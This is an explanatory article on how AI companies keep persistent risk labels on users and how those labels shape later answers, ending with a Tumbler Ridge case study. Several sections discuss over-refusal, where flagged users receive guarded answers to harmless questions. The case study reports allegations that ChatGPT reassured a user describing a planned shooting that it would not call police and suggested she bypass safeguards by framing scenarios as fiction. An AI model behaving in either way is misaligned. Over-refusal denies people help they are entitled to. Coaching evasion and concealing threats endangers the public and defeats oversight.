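# Persistent Risk Labels on Users and How They Shape Later AI Behavior

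## What is a persistent risk label on a user?

A persistent risk label is a note, score or flag that an AI company stores about a user after its software or staff classify the user as posing or facing a risk. The risk may be suicide or self-harm, violence towards someone else, or misuse of the service. The label is persistent because it remains after the conversation that prompted it. Another part of the system can retrieve it weeks later, and the assistant may then answer more cautiously or decline to answer, even when the new request is unrelated to the original event.

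These labels matter more now that chat assistants carry information from one conversation to the next. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) describes a shift from assistants that started each session without any memory of the user to ones that remember each user across sessions.

An invented user, Ruth, tells a chat assistant on 3 March that she wants to die. In September she has a bad back and asks the same assistant for the maximum safe dose of a common painkiller. Pharmacists routinely answer this question, but after the March message it could also come from someone planning an overdose. Ruth may have recovered by April, or she may have been getting worse for six months without telling anyone, and the wording of her September question fits both. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) gives the general reason for considering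 earlier messages: a request that seems ordinary by itself can mean something very different alongside earlier signs of distress.

### Memory, refusals and bans

Assistants ordinarily use memory to personalise their answers, for example by remembering that a user is vegetarian or writes in Python. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how assistants support people's mental health over many conversations, draws on reverse-engineered accounts of what the leading chatbots keep. According to these accounts, the chatbots keep a lasting store of facts about the user and a short list of dated summaries of recent chats. The system gives the model these summaries without first checking whether they resemble the current question. The model also has tools for adding and deleting memory entries.

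Unlike ordinary memory, a risk label is meant to change how the assistant handles danger. OpenAI makes this distinction for its safety summaries, which are short notes about earlier safety-relevant conversations. It says they are not meant for general personalisation or long-term memory. The distinction is less clear in practice. If Ruth's ordinary memory included the sentence "User struggles with suicidal thoughts", the model would read it in September along with everything else, and it could affect the model's replies as a risk label would, even though nobody wrote it as one.

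Refusing a request or switching models partway through a conversation is a decision about the message at hand. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes a router that sends sensitive parts of a conversation, such as signs of acute distress, to a different model in real time. Such a router might well have redirected Ruth's messages on 3 March. If the company kept no record that a later system could read, her September question would get the same answer as anyone else's.

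A banned user loses access to the service and knows it. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes bans for violence as a matter directly between the company and the user, which makes clear to the user that they have crossed a line. A user with a risk label keeps their account and may notice only that some answers have become more guarded, if they notice any change.

### The life of a label

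A label goes through six steps. A system detects an event, writes a record of it and stores the record. Later a system reads the record, and the assistant's behaviour changes. At some point somebody reviews the record, or it expires.

Systems usually detect risk with a classifier, a program that scores text or behaviour for a category such as self-harm. People have to choose the threshold score above which the system responds. A low threshold catches more users in real danger, but it also produces more false positives, which are people wrongly labelled as a risk because they were, for example, quoting a song, drafting a novel or exaggerating about a bad day. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but misses more people in danger.

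The mix of errors also depends on the base rate, the share of users who are in the risky state at a given time. When few users are in that state, nearly everyone the classifier scores is an ordinary user, so even a low error rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. OpenAI contrasts hundreds of millions of safe interactions a day with the "much rarer" cases that need added caution.

Next, the system has to turn a conversation into a record, which can be a number, a ticked category or a sentence. OpenAI uses a model trained for safety reasoning to write its summaries. The form matters because a tick beside "self-harm" leaves out what Ruth wrote, when she wrote it, and whether she mentioned a plan, all of which a sentence can include.

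The retention period for a label's data is easy to confuse with the label's expiry. The retention period is how long the company keeps the data, while expiry is when the label stops affecting answers without anyone having to ask. A company could let Ruth's label expire after a month and still keep the underlying record for years.

A later system then reads the label, either on every request or only on some. OpenAI says it uses safety summaries only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. Some part of the system must therefore first decide that a painkiller question is relevant and a question about train times is not, and this second judgement can also be wrong.

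The change in behaviour can be mild or severe. The responses OpenAI lists are calming the situation, withholding details and steering the user towards safer alternatives. Some restrictions work as an account-level check, which applies to all of a user's requests. A request-level check assesses each request separately, based on its content. A safety summary combines features of both, since the note stays with the user but is supposed to affect only certain requests. If Ruth really is asking about her back and the assistant withholds the dose, that is over-refusal, which means declining or weakening help with a harmless request.

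People review only some cases. OpenAI reserves deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria, for a limited subset of cases with signs of potentially serious real-world harm. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, OpenAI gave very few people the job of searching millions of messages, and they fell behind. Such reviewers look for danger, and checking whether an old label still holds is a separate job. If nobody does it, the label ends only when it expires.

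### From a passing state to a lasting trait

A label such as "is suicidal" reads like a description of a trait, even if the classifier that applied it detected a temporary state. The label can become false without anyone changing it, and a system that reads it months later has no way to tell. A dated record, such as "was suicidal on 3 March", stays true. An outdated label is different from a false positive, because the classifier may have been right about the user when it applied the label.

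Summarising a conversation for storage can be enough to turn the first sentence into the second. A long conversation becomes one line, the date drops out, and the past tense becomes the present. Zaman and Hoque have the most direct evidence that something like this happens, though it comes from ordinary memory and not from risk labels. They examined ChatGPT histories donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, including 7,051 memory entries from 766 people. In about 95% of cases, the user had not asked ChatGPT to remember anything. They checked this by searching the preceding message for phrases such as "remember this" in several languages, which could miss requests worded in unusual ways, but there would have to be a great many of those to change the result.

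The study claims that ChatGPT's memory turned temporary complaints into permanent traits. One entry recorded in the present tense that the "User experiences a persistent dry cough", with a low evening fever, as if the cough were a lasting fact about the person. Another noted outpatient treatment for opioid use disorder, a weaker example because such treatment often does last for months or years. Both are illustrations, with identifying details altered for privacy, and they do not establish how common the problem is. Active symptoms made up 16% of the health disclosures in conversations but only about 4% of those in memory, and stigmatised conditions, a group that includes mental health, fell from about 8% to under 5%. ChatGPT seems to have saved such details less readily than a user's age or occupation, so the problem is how it worded the ones it did save. The study also covers an older version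 of the memory feature, which OpenAI has since replaced with one that works continuously in the background.

*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a test of how faulty memories mislead AI agents, lists the same problem as a failure called "historical label fixation", in which an agent treats an early, tentative impression as a settled diagnosis.

One remedy is to record recovery as well as crisis. *Remembering Is Not Enough* divides a crisis into stages. The user advances one stage after two separate messages that show signs of improvement, such as talk of the future or support from family and professionals, and any new crisis returns them to the first stage. The system also marks old memories as background, so that the model does not treat them as something the user has just said. This would be a clear improvement on a bare flag as a rule for labels, but it depends on people reporting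 that they feel better. If Ruth spent the summer asking about recipes and tax forms, she would have given no sign of recovery, and on a strict reading she would still be in the acute stage when she hurt her back.

Another approach is to limit how far a user's history can justify a flag. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of 20,000 real conversations with a mental health AI, includes instructions for judging whether a suicide-risk flag was warranted. Under these instructions, the evaluator can use history to interpret what someone says now, such as "still feeling this way", but history cannot be the main reason for a flag. The evaluator also needs current evidence before assuming that suicidal thoughts have continued. If the current session would look unremarkable without the history, the flag is probably unjustified.

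By that standard, Ruth's September question should raise no flag. OpenAI's reasoning suggests otherwise, because its safety summaries are meant for cases where a later conversation looks harmless until it is read alongside an earlier one. The two positions are partly compatible, since the first concerns when to raise an alarm and the second concerns how carefully to answer. A company could answer Ruth with some care without flagging her again. But the positions differ on whether what happened in March can be the deciding reason for how the company responds in September.

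### Labelling theory

The sociologist Howard Becker argued in *Outsiders* (1963) that deviance results from other people applying rules and sanctions to a person, and is not a quality of what the person does. He therefore warned researchers that some people labelled deviant have broken no rule, and that many who have broken one were never labelled. Likewise, a company's list of flagged users can include users who are not at risk and omit users who are.

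Thomas Scheff applied the idea to psychiatry in *Being Mentally Ill* (1966). He reinterpreted the symptoms of mental illness as violations of "residual rules", norms so taken for granted that nobody states them, such as looking at a person's eyes rather than their ear during conversation. *Labeling Theories*, a set of university teaching notes, lists the nine propositions of his theory. Two are relevant to Ruth: that most rule-breaking of this kind is temporary, and that among people who do it, labelling is the most important single cause of a lasting "career" as a deviant. *Label matters*, a recent study of how people perceive depression, summarizes the theory as two effects: others treat the labelled person according to their idea of mental illness, and the person takes on the role of someone who is mentally ill.

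The second effect drew heavy criticism. Walter Gove, the best-known opponent, held that people apply such labels far less capriciously than Scheff supposed and that the harm is smaller. In the 1980s Bruce Link and colleagues responded with a modified theory. They dropped the claim that labels directly cause mental illness and argued that people learn early in life how others regard the mentally ill, so someone who then receives the label expects rejection. *A qualitative exploration of the experience of individual-level stigma among adolescents* describes how people in this position protect themselves through secrecy, by seeing less of others or by trying to educate them, which brings social and psychological problems of its own. Link tested part of the theory in New York in 1987. Among people with a psychiatric label, those who expected more rejection were more demoralised and more likely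 to have lost income or work. He found no such association among people without the label. This is what the theory predicts, but the correlation does not show how much of the expectation came from having already lost a job.

The first effect carries over to AI systems almost unchanged, because the label is meant to change how the assistant treats the user. The second effect, expecting rejection because of the label, can occur only if the user knows or suspects that the label exists. If Ruth came to suspect that one night in March was the reason for the guarded answers she got in September, Link's theory would predict secrecy, and she might not tell the assistant the next time she felt as she did that night. This is a conjecture from research on interactions between people, and it would need testing on users of AI.

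*Updating Labelling Theory* (Scheff, 2010) warns equally against automatic labelling and automatic "normalizing", Scheff's word for treating odd behaviour as acceptable, because normalizing can end up enabling harm. Its main example is a film in which a man treats a life-size doll as a real person. His doctor asks whether he can look after himself and whether he has been violent before she declines to diagnose him.

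## Which risk labels do AI companies keep, and what does each one trigger?

OpenAI built its safety summaries for events like Ruth's message of 3 March. It has also described systems that react to signs of violence, an estimate that the user is a child, and repeated suspicious requests about hacking or biology. These systems differ widely in how long their effects last and how much the user learns about them. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, has published how long it keeps both flagged conversations and the scores its software gives them.

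### Safety summaries

OpenAI announced the summaries on 14 May 2026 for suicide, self-harm and harm to other people. A model writes them, and OpenAI trained ChatGPT to take them into account. Psychiatrists and psychologists from the company's Global Physicians Network advised on when to write a summary, how much earlier context matters, and how long ChatGPT should consider it. The summaries have a time limit, but OpenAI did not give it in the announcement. Ruth's painkiller question in September would get an ordinary answer if the limit were 30 days, but might not if it were a year.

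OpenAI tested the changes on conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations and measured how often the model gave the intended safe response. When the warning signs came earlier in the same long conversation, safe responses rose by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Summaries matter when the signs are in a separate conversation. In those tests, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, rose by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

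These gains are hard to interpret because OpenAI did not publish the starting rates. If the 39% is a relative increase, a model that responded safely 30% of the time would now do so about 42% of the time and still fail in most cases, while one that started at 60% would reach about 83%. OpenAI also deliberately chose difficult cases, so neither the old nor the new rate would describe ordinary use.

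For someone like Ruth, a bigger gap is that these tests cover only people in danger, so a model that became guarded with everyone who had a summary would do well on them. To learn whether summaries make ChatGPT too guarded, OpenAI would also need to test people whose summary is accurate and whose later question is innocent. The closest result it reported is a comparison of everyday chats, in which users had no meaningful preference between answers written with and without summaries. That is good evidence that a summary does not spoil help with recipes or tax forms, where ChatGPT is supposed to ignore it anyway. It is much weaker evidence about a question on painkiller doses, and over-refusal is most likely with harmless questions like that one, which sound dangerous after a crisis.

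OpenAI also scored the summaries. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality. The factuality score is more worrying, because a summary that mentioned a suicide plan Ruth never had would be highly relevant but false. On a scale from 1 to 5, an average of 4.34 could mean that most summaries contain a small error, or that about five in six are perfect and one in six is completely wrong. The truth is probably somewhere between, but OpenAI published only the averages and did not say whether people or models gave the scores.

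Even if every summary were factual, a system could still misjudge a user. If Ruth had been quoting a song, "the user wrote that she wanted to die" would be an accurate summary of her message, but a system would be wrong to treat her as suicidal because of it. The announcement does not include a false-positive rate, which is needed to measure such errors. OpenAI also did not mention notifying users or letting them read, correct or delete summaries. It said it might later try similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

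### Signs of violence

OpenAI announced further rules for violence on 30 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026), which summarises the company's post, ChatGPT will be more cautious about giving information that someone could misuse when recent chats show warning signs of possible violence. The rule refers to plural "chats", so a sign in one conversation can presumably affect the next. OpenAI did not define warning signs and said it was still working on how to recognise them reliably. It is unclear whether the rule relies on safety summaries, which already covered harm to others, or on a separate record.

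ChatGPT will also be able to end a conversation automatically if the user seems to be fixating on violence or on seriously harming someone. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that OpenAI may pause the account for a time if several chats end for this reason. Applying this rule requires storing a count of ended chats, so each ending is a small risk label. A crime writer who spent three evenings on the same murder could build up such a count even if no single evening seemed serious to her. Neither Bot Mutiny nor Constantin reports how many endings lead to a pause, how long a pause lasts, or when an old ending stops counting.

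The same post includes a rule that doesn't depend on a label. ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, including how attackers got their weapons, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. Historians and journalists lose detail that they could find elsewhere online. But the rule doesn't require judging who is dangerous, so no one can be misjudged, and what a user said months earlier doesn't affect the answer.

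Some flags lead to review by OpenAI's staff. In April 2026 OpenAI said it finds potentially concerning activity with classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which recognises copies of known files. Trained staff then look at the flagged account or conversation in context, including any relevant pattern of behaviour over time. They can decide that the user broke the rules, pass the case on for closer review, or dismiss it as low risk. OpenAI did not say what happens to a flag after a reviewer dismisses it. If it stays on file, the next reviewer could see it as part of a pattern and find two mistaken flags more convincing than one.

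When reviewers find a serious enough violation, OpenAI may disable the account, ban the user's other accounts and try to stop the person from opening new ones. To block new accounts, it must keep something that identifies the person after the old account is gone. OpenAI says it reviews appeals from banned users. It has not described a similar appeal for users who keep their accounts but get more cautious answers, and users who don't know about the caution would have no reason to ask for one.

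A flag can also lead to a police referral. OpenAI notifies the police when it believes a user poses an imminent and credible risk to others, even if the user has not specified a target, a method and a time. It made more than 200 such referrals between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not say how many led to arrests or charges, or how the total compares with earlier quarters.

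One of the two cases OpenAI cited as a success involved a Brazilian farmer accused of spending two months telling ChatGPT how he would murder his eight-year-old son and attack the police. He spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic bracelet. He denies guilt, and his lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators the farmer's messages without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may still have prevented a killing, but if the lawyer is right, investigators had to judge what the man meant without seeing what he was responding to.

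OpenAI follows a similar series of steps when people ask ChatGPT for child sexual abuse material. EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts* lists a warning, a possible temporary suspension and, after repeated violations, permanent removal.

OpenAI may release more information about violence flags in early 2027, when it plans to publish the first of its twice-yearly Community Safety Reports. It has promised "relevant data" and anonymised examples but, as Rijo notes, has not committed to publishing the number of bans, the number of chats ChatGPT ended, or the error rate of its age predictions.

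### Predicted age

Age prediction labels someone as a probable child rather than as dangerous or suicidal, but it works in much the same way. A system infers something about the user from past behaviour, and that inference changes later answers on unrelated subjects.

OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists some of the signals used to predict a user's age, including the general topics they discuss, the times of day they use ChatGPT and the age of their account. The prediction can change over time and can override the date of birth the user gave at signup. In its early plans, OpenAI said it would default to the under-18 version when it was not confident about someone's age. That amounts to setting a low threshold, which misses fewer children but misjudges more adults.

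OpenAI automatically places users its system estimates to be under 18 in ChatGPT for Teens, which it launched in August 2026. This version reduces graphic violence, sexual or violent roleplay, dangerous viral challenges and content that promotes unhealthy dieting. Under the October rules, it will also withhold practical information about weapons and security systems, even when the user shows no sign of violent intent. The system might misclassify an adult, such as a teacher who asks about homework every afternoon, and she might then get less help with a question about her burglar alarm.

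When a new prediction moves an adult's account into the teen version of ChatGPT, OpenAI tells the user by email and with a prompt in ChatGPT. The user can also see the account's age category in the settings. To correct it, the user gives a live selfie or a government ID to Persona, a separate company that checks ages. In Italy, Persona may ask for both. Persona deletes the images within seven days and sends OpenAI the age information, but not the images. If Persona confirms that the user is an adult, OpenAI lifts the restrictions and stops running age prediction on the account.

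That last step makes the correction permanent. Without it, the system could label the teacher a teenager again after she had proved her age, just because she asked about more homework. But a person whom the system has misjudged must hand over more personal information to correct the mistake, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some adults resented this. Not every account shows the option to verify, though OpenAI says that adults can use it at any time if an updated prediction has moved them out of the adult version. The October post gave no figure for accounts in the wrong age group, so the number of people who need to verify is unknown.

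Age is an unusually easy label to correct because a user can prove it with a passport. Someone who is no longer suicidal has no document to show that, and a security researcher can prove her identity more easily than her intentions. OpenAI could still copy other parts of the age system for its safety summaries, such as the email, the visible setting and the rule that a successful correction lasts.

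### Cybersecurity and biology

OpenAI has changed its cyber safeguards several times in 2026, mainly over whether to restrict the account or the request. The safeguards began with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released early in the year. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to judge severe risks. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, classifiers looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, an older model with weaker cyber skills.

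Rerouted users still got an answer, but from a less capable model. The request logs showed which model had replied, and OpenAI was adding a notice to its tools. Users could report a mistake through a feedback command. They could also regain access to the stronger model by joining the Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which required them to verify their identity.

OpenAI recognised that this programme would not suit everyone and said it planned to move "from account-level safety checks to request-level checks in most cases". That would help a student who asks how to exploit a server and then asks about web page layout, because only her first question would go to the weaker model.

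OpenAI released GPT-5.6 with additional safety checks for cybersecurity and biology. If an account had recently sent many requests that OpenAI's systems identified as risky, these checks could apply to every request it made, whatever the subject. OpenAI also said that once the model reached ChatGPT, the checks could apply across ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool. Someone who had sent many programming requests flagged as risky could then get slower responses to unrelated requests, such as one for a recipe.

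The check delays the answer, and if the answer passes, the user receives it as usual. If it fails, the user sees a message saying that ChatGPT or Codex cannot show the content. The user can also retry with a faster, less capable model that does not use this check. OpenAI told users that a notice does not by itself mean they have broken the rules.

The account-level version was temporary, but OpenAI gave no fixed duration because new risky activity could extend it. Extending it is reasonable for someone who keeps trying to get help with an attack, but for a professional whose ordinary work keeps setting off the classifier, it might never end. Giving a response a thumbs-down would not lift the checks immediately, and OpenAI directed people who were repeatedly blocked by mistake to its support staff.

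A later version of the same help page, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, no longer mentions account-level checks. OpenAI may have dropped the checks or only shortened the page. Some rerouting certainly continued. A troubleshooting guide from November 2026 still lists a message for when OpenAI has temporarily limited access or sent the request to a fallback model. The guide does not make clear whether the limit depends on the account's history or on the single request.

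The guide is for members of Daybreak, the current name of the Trusted Access programme. Membership is roughly the opposite of a risk label, because it is a stored record that the company trusts someone to do sensitive work. A researcher whom the classifier has wrongly flagged can therefore try to join instead of disputing the flag, but joining has become harder. Early in 2026 an individual had to verify their identity. By October they also needed a paid plan, stronger account security and a physical security key. Support staff cannot overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it, and approved members still encounter some blocks.

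The clearest evidence that OpenAI still treats some users differently comes from GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company trained the model so that it can refuse more conservatively for users "flagged as potentially high risk". The stricter setting also covers a broader range of dual-use subjects, meaning knowledge that helps both attackers and defenders. Two people could therefore ask Astra the same question and get different answers because one of them is flagged.

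OpenAI does not explain in the overview what leads to this flag or when it ends. It describes the feature alongside Astra's resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model out of its safeguards, so the flag probably concerns misuse more than distress. OpenAI also reports that Astra refuses harmless requests less often than its predecessor, but does not say whether this is true for flagged users, who are the most likely to face such refusals.

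Developers can build OpenAI's models into their own products through its API, the interface that lets their software send requests. In these products, a risk label can affect customers who did nothing suspicious. According to OpenAI's current *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access to its most cyber-capable models when suspicious activity passes a threshold. Developers can send a "safety identifier" with each request, a code that distinguishes one of their customers from another. With these identifiers, OpenAI can withdraw access from a single customer, after human review and warnings. Without them, it may cut off the developer's whole organisation. A small firm with 400 customers and no identifiers could lose the model for all of them because of one customer's activity.

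This loss of access lasts seven days, though a developer can contact support to regain it sooner. OpenAI acknowledges that the system may occasionally flag legitimate security research because the company is still calibrating the safeguards. The rules also apply to organisations with Zero Data Retention, whose request content OpenAI does not keep. For these organisations, OpenAI also blocks individual suspicious requests, and it can still limit a user or organisation that passes the threshold. It must therefore keep some tally of suspicious activity, which means a company can keep a risk label on someone after discarding the conversation that led to it.

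An organisation that repeatedly sends GPT-5 high-risk requests about biology or chemistry gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue beyond a set period, usually seven days, OpenAI stops the organisation's access. This period gives the organisation time to deal with the problem, unlike the seven days in the cyber rules, which are the length of the penalty.

The biology rules for individual customers are even stricter. OpenAI may first delay a customer's answers while it runs more checks. If it is highly confident of a violation, it blocks the customer's identifier from all future GPT-5 requests, and it "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier". A customer blocked by mistake would have no remedy, even if OpenAI acknowledged the mistake. Developers create the identifiers, so the block probably does not follow the person to another company's product, but OpenAI asks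 developers to stop blocked customers from opening new accounts.

OpenAI sends its API warnings to the developer, who may or may not pass them on. Users of OpenAI's own products can receive warnings directly, though in *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email* one user complains that the warning email did not identify the activity that triggered it.

### Anthropic's flags and scores

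Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives retention limits for Claude's consumer plans. When a user deletes an ordinary conversation, Anthropic removes it from the chat history immediately and from its storage systems within 30 days. If its automated systems flag a conversation as violating the Usage Policy, Anthropic keeps the user's messages and Claude's replies for up to two years and the "trust and safety classification scores" for up to seven years.

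The scores can therefore outlast the conversation by five years. During that time, nobody could reread what the user wrote to check whether the classifier was right. A high score for violence would look the same whether it came from a threat or a chapter of a thriller. Keeping only the score would reveal less in a leak than keeping the transcript, but it also removes the evidence that a wrongly flagged user would most need.

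Anthropic's page doesn't indicate that Claude can see these scores or that they affect its answers. The page is about storage, and the only related purpose it gives is combating violations of the Usage Policy. A company could use old scores to recognise repeat offenders or check how well a classifier works without changing its AI's replies. The seven-year retention period therefore doesn't show that Claude treats a flagged user with suspicion for that long.

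### The systems compared

OpenAI usually shows a message when it blocks, slows or reroutes a request, though users would probably notice these changes anyway. It does not mention notifying users in its accounts of safety summaries and Astra's stricter refusals, which would be much harder to detect. In the table, "not disclosed" means the detail is missing from the company's announcement or help page for the system, and "not reported" means it is missing from Bot Mutiny's and Constantin's accounts of the October rules.

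| System | Trigger | Stored record | Effect on later answers | Duration | Does the user learn of it? | Route of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI safety summaries (May 2026) | Signs of suicide, self-harm or harm to others | Short note written by a model | More caution, fewer details, safer alternatives | "Limited time"; length not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI caution after signs of violence (October 2026) | Warning signs in recent chats | Not reported | More conservative with information open to misuse | "Recent" chats; length not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
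| OpenAI ended chats and pauses (October 2026) | Apparent fixation on violence | Apparently a count of ended chats | Chat ends; account may pause after several | Temporary; length not reported | Chat visibly ends; other notice not reported | Not reported |
| OpenAI bans for violence | Violation found after review | Not disclosed | No access; may extend to other accounts | Not disclosed | Yes | Appeal to OpenAI |
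| ChatGPT age prediction | Topics, times of use, age of account and other signals | Age category | Teen restrictions | Until the prediction changes or the user proves their age | Yes, by email and prompt when an adult account moves; also in settings | Selfie or identity document through Persona |
| GPT-5.3-Codex rerouting (early 2026) | Suspicious cyber activity | Not disclosed | Answers from GPT-5.2 | Not disclosed; Trusted Access restored the model | Yes, in logs and some tools | Feedback command |
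| GPT-5.6 additional checks (mid-2026) | Many recent risky cyber or biology requests | Record of recent activity | Possible checks on every request | Temporary; new activity extends it | Yes, by a message during the check | OpenAI support |
| GPT-6 Astra stricter refusals (September 2026) | "Potentially high risk" flag; criteria not in the overview | A flag; details not in the overview | More refusals on dual-use subjects | Not in the overview | Not in the overview | Not in the overview |
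| OpenAI API, cybersecurity | Suspicious activity above a threshold | Activity by customer identifier or organisation | Loss of access to certain models | 7 days | Developer sees an error; customer depends on developer | OpenAI support |
| OpenAI API, biology and chemistry | Repeated high-risk requests or a high-confidence violation | Activity by organisation; blocked identifier | Delays, then loss of access to GPT-5 | No end date for a blocked identifier | Developer gets a warning or error; customer depends on developer | OpenAI cannot currently unblock an identifier |
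| Anthropic flags and scores | Automated flag for violating the Usage Policy | Conversation and classification scores | None disclosed | Storage up to 2 years for conversations, 7 for scores | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

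## What can go wrong when an assistant keeps no record of past risk?

Suppose a man tells a chat assistant on Monday that he would like to kill his former boss. On Wednesday, in a new conversation, he asks how to find out where someone lives. On Friday, in another, he asks how long the police usually take to reach a remote farmhouse. Journalists and nervous homeowners often ask questions like the last two, so an assistant that judges each request separately would probably answer both. The assistant could help him even if its request-level check worked as designed, because the danger only becomes clear when someone reads the three conversations together.

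OpenAI made the same argument in April 2026, writing that a message can look harmless while a pattern across conversations suggests "something more concerning". In its later tests, the model did better with safety summaries, which suggests that it was missing some of the danger without them.

Some users deliberately split a request across chats. If a man explains why he wants an address and the assistant refuses to find it, he can ask again in a new chat without the explanation. If the assistant keeps no record, the refusal delays him by only a minute, and he learns what to leave out. Other people split requests without meaning to hide anything, as Ruth would if she asked about painkillers the day after her crisis.

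A label helps in these cases because one message was alarming enough to trigger it. If the man had never mentioned his boss, nothing he asked would have stood out. To catch him, the company would have to store everyone's ordinary questions and search them for patterns, which is far more intrusive than keeping a note about people who have threatened someone.

### One day later and six months later

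Suppose Ruth tells an assistant that she wants to die, and the next day asks it for the maximum safe dose of a painkiller. An assistant with no record of the first conversation gives her the same answer it gives everyone. A friend she had told would first ask how she was feeling, and might offer to come round.

Caution does little harm on 4 March, because if Ruth's back really does hurt, she can read the packet or ask a pharmacist. But if she is planning an overdose, an ordinary answer could help to kill her. Even a modest chance of that justifies some care, and the chance is higher than that one day after the crisis.

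The same two mistakes are possible and just as serious in September, but by then the March message is weaker evidence of her current state. If she has been getting worse without saying so, it is still the only warning the company has. The case for a label in September therefore depends on how long such crises last and how often they return. That hardly matters on 4 March, and an assistant with no memory of risk fails her even then, when a label is most likely to be accurate.

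### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Police said she injured about 25 others, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). Dupré's *OpenAI Hit With Barrage of Lawsuits Over Failure to Report School Shooter* gives the number as 27.

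OpenAI had flagged her account eight months earlier, in June 2025, when an automated system detected it and staff reviewed it. The flag was for "gun violence activity and planning", according to one of the lawsuits that followed (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised by Fortune (2026). OpenAI banned the account that month but did not contact the police. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister on 26 February 2026 that the company had not found "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

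The plaintiffs dispute how OpenAI reached that decision. They allege that its investigators saw a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but that Chris Lehane's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had taken part in the decision, and denied that public relations had influenced it.

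Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return, but O'Leary says the company discovered this account only after her name became public. The lawsuits allege that she had no safeguards to evade. Dupré reports that they quote a customer service message telling users they can register again after 30 days, or immediately with a different email address. The lawsuits present this as the advice users get after a deactivation, but the message refers to the "deletion" of an account, so OpenAI may have written it for people who close their own accounts.

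More of the chats became public on 8 December 2026, and *‘Barbie with a body count’* (Johnson, 2026) describes them based on the families' complaints. In spring 2025 Van Rootselaar wrote that she thought about carrying out a mass casualty attack. ChatGPT allegedly replied that many people have violent thoughts without intending to act on them. She answered that she enjoyed the thoughts and sometimes considered acting on them. In another exchange she asked whether she should carry out a shooting at West Edmonton Mall, and later wrote that she was going to. ChatGPT allegedly told her that it was taking this seriously and also wrote, "I'm not calling the cops."

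If the complaints quote these exchanges accurately, ChatGPT could have responded better without any memory of past conversations. The plan was in the messages themselves, and a competent check of each request would have caught it. Nobody can know whether a different reply would have changed her mind, but when someone describes a massacre, an assistant should not reassure her that it will keep her secret.

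A record might have mattered more when she presented her questions as fiction. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) cites a September report in Mother Jones that ChatGPT advised her to get around its safeguards by calling mass shooting scenarios fictional or hypothetical. Many novelists write about shootings, so a stranger's claim that a scenario is fictional is plausible, but it is much less so from someone who has already said that she thinks about carrying one out.

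In June 2025, though, OpenAI did have a record of the risk, and it responded with the most severe restriction available. The ban failed because it applied to an account, and she could open another. One exchange in the complaints, about whether people would idolise her as a female shooter, took place after the ban, six months before the attack, so it was presumably on the second account. A safety summary stored with the first account would probably have been useless by then. To make a label follow her, OpenAI would have had to recognise her as the same person, and a company can do that reliably only by collecting identifying details from everyone who signs up. The ban may even have made things worse, because she moved from an account that staff were worried about to one that nobody was watching.

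A police referral is the most likely of the three to have made a difference, because it would have given the police eight months to act. OpenAI has since relaxed its referral criteria, and O'Leary says it would refer the same account today. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised to the town for not alerting the police. What the police would have done is still uncertain. When OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the lawsuits, it argued that they should be heard in British Columbia because they involve the province's policing, mental health treatment and gun rules (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The effect of a referral would have depended on much the same things.

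Someone has to read the conversation once, while it is recent, and decide whether to make a referral. That also doesn't require a label that changes the assistant's later answers.

OpenAI promised Canada direct contacts for its police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems. In July 2026 it said it would also tell parents with linked accounts when a teenager breaks its rules on violence (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*). Under these changes, as under the October rules on violence, OpenAI still decides when to call the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, wants a national threshold for reporting. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining the safety systems make money from them.

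### Raine v. OpenAI

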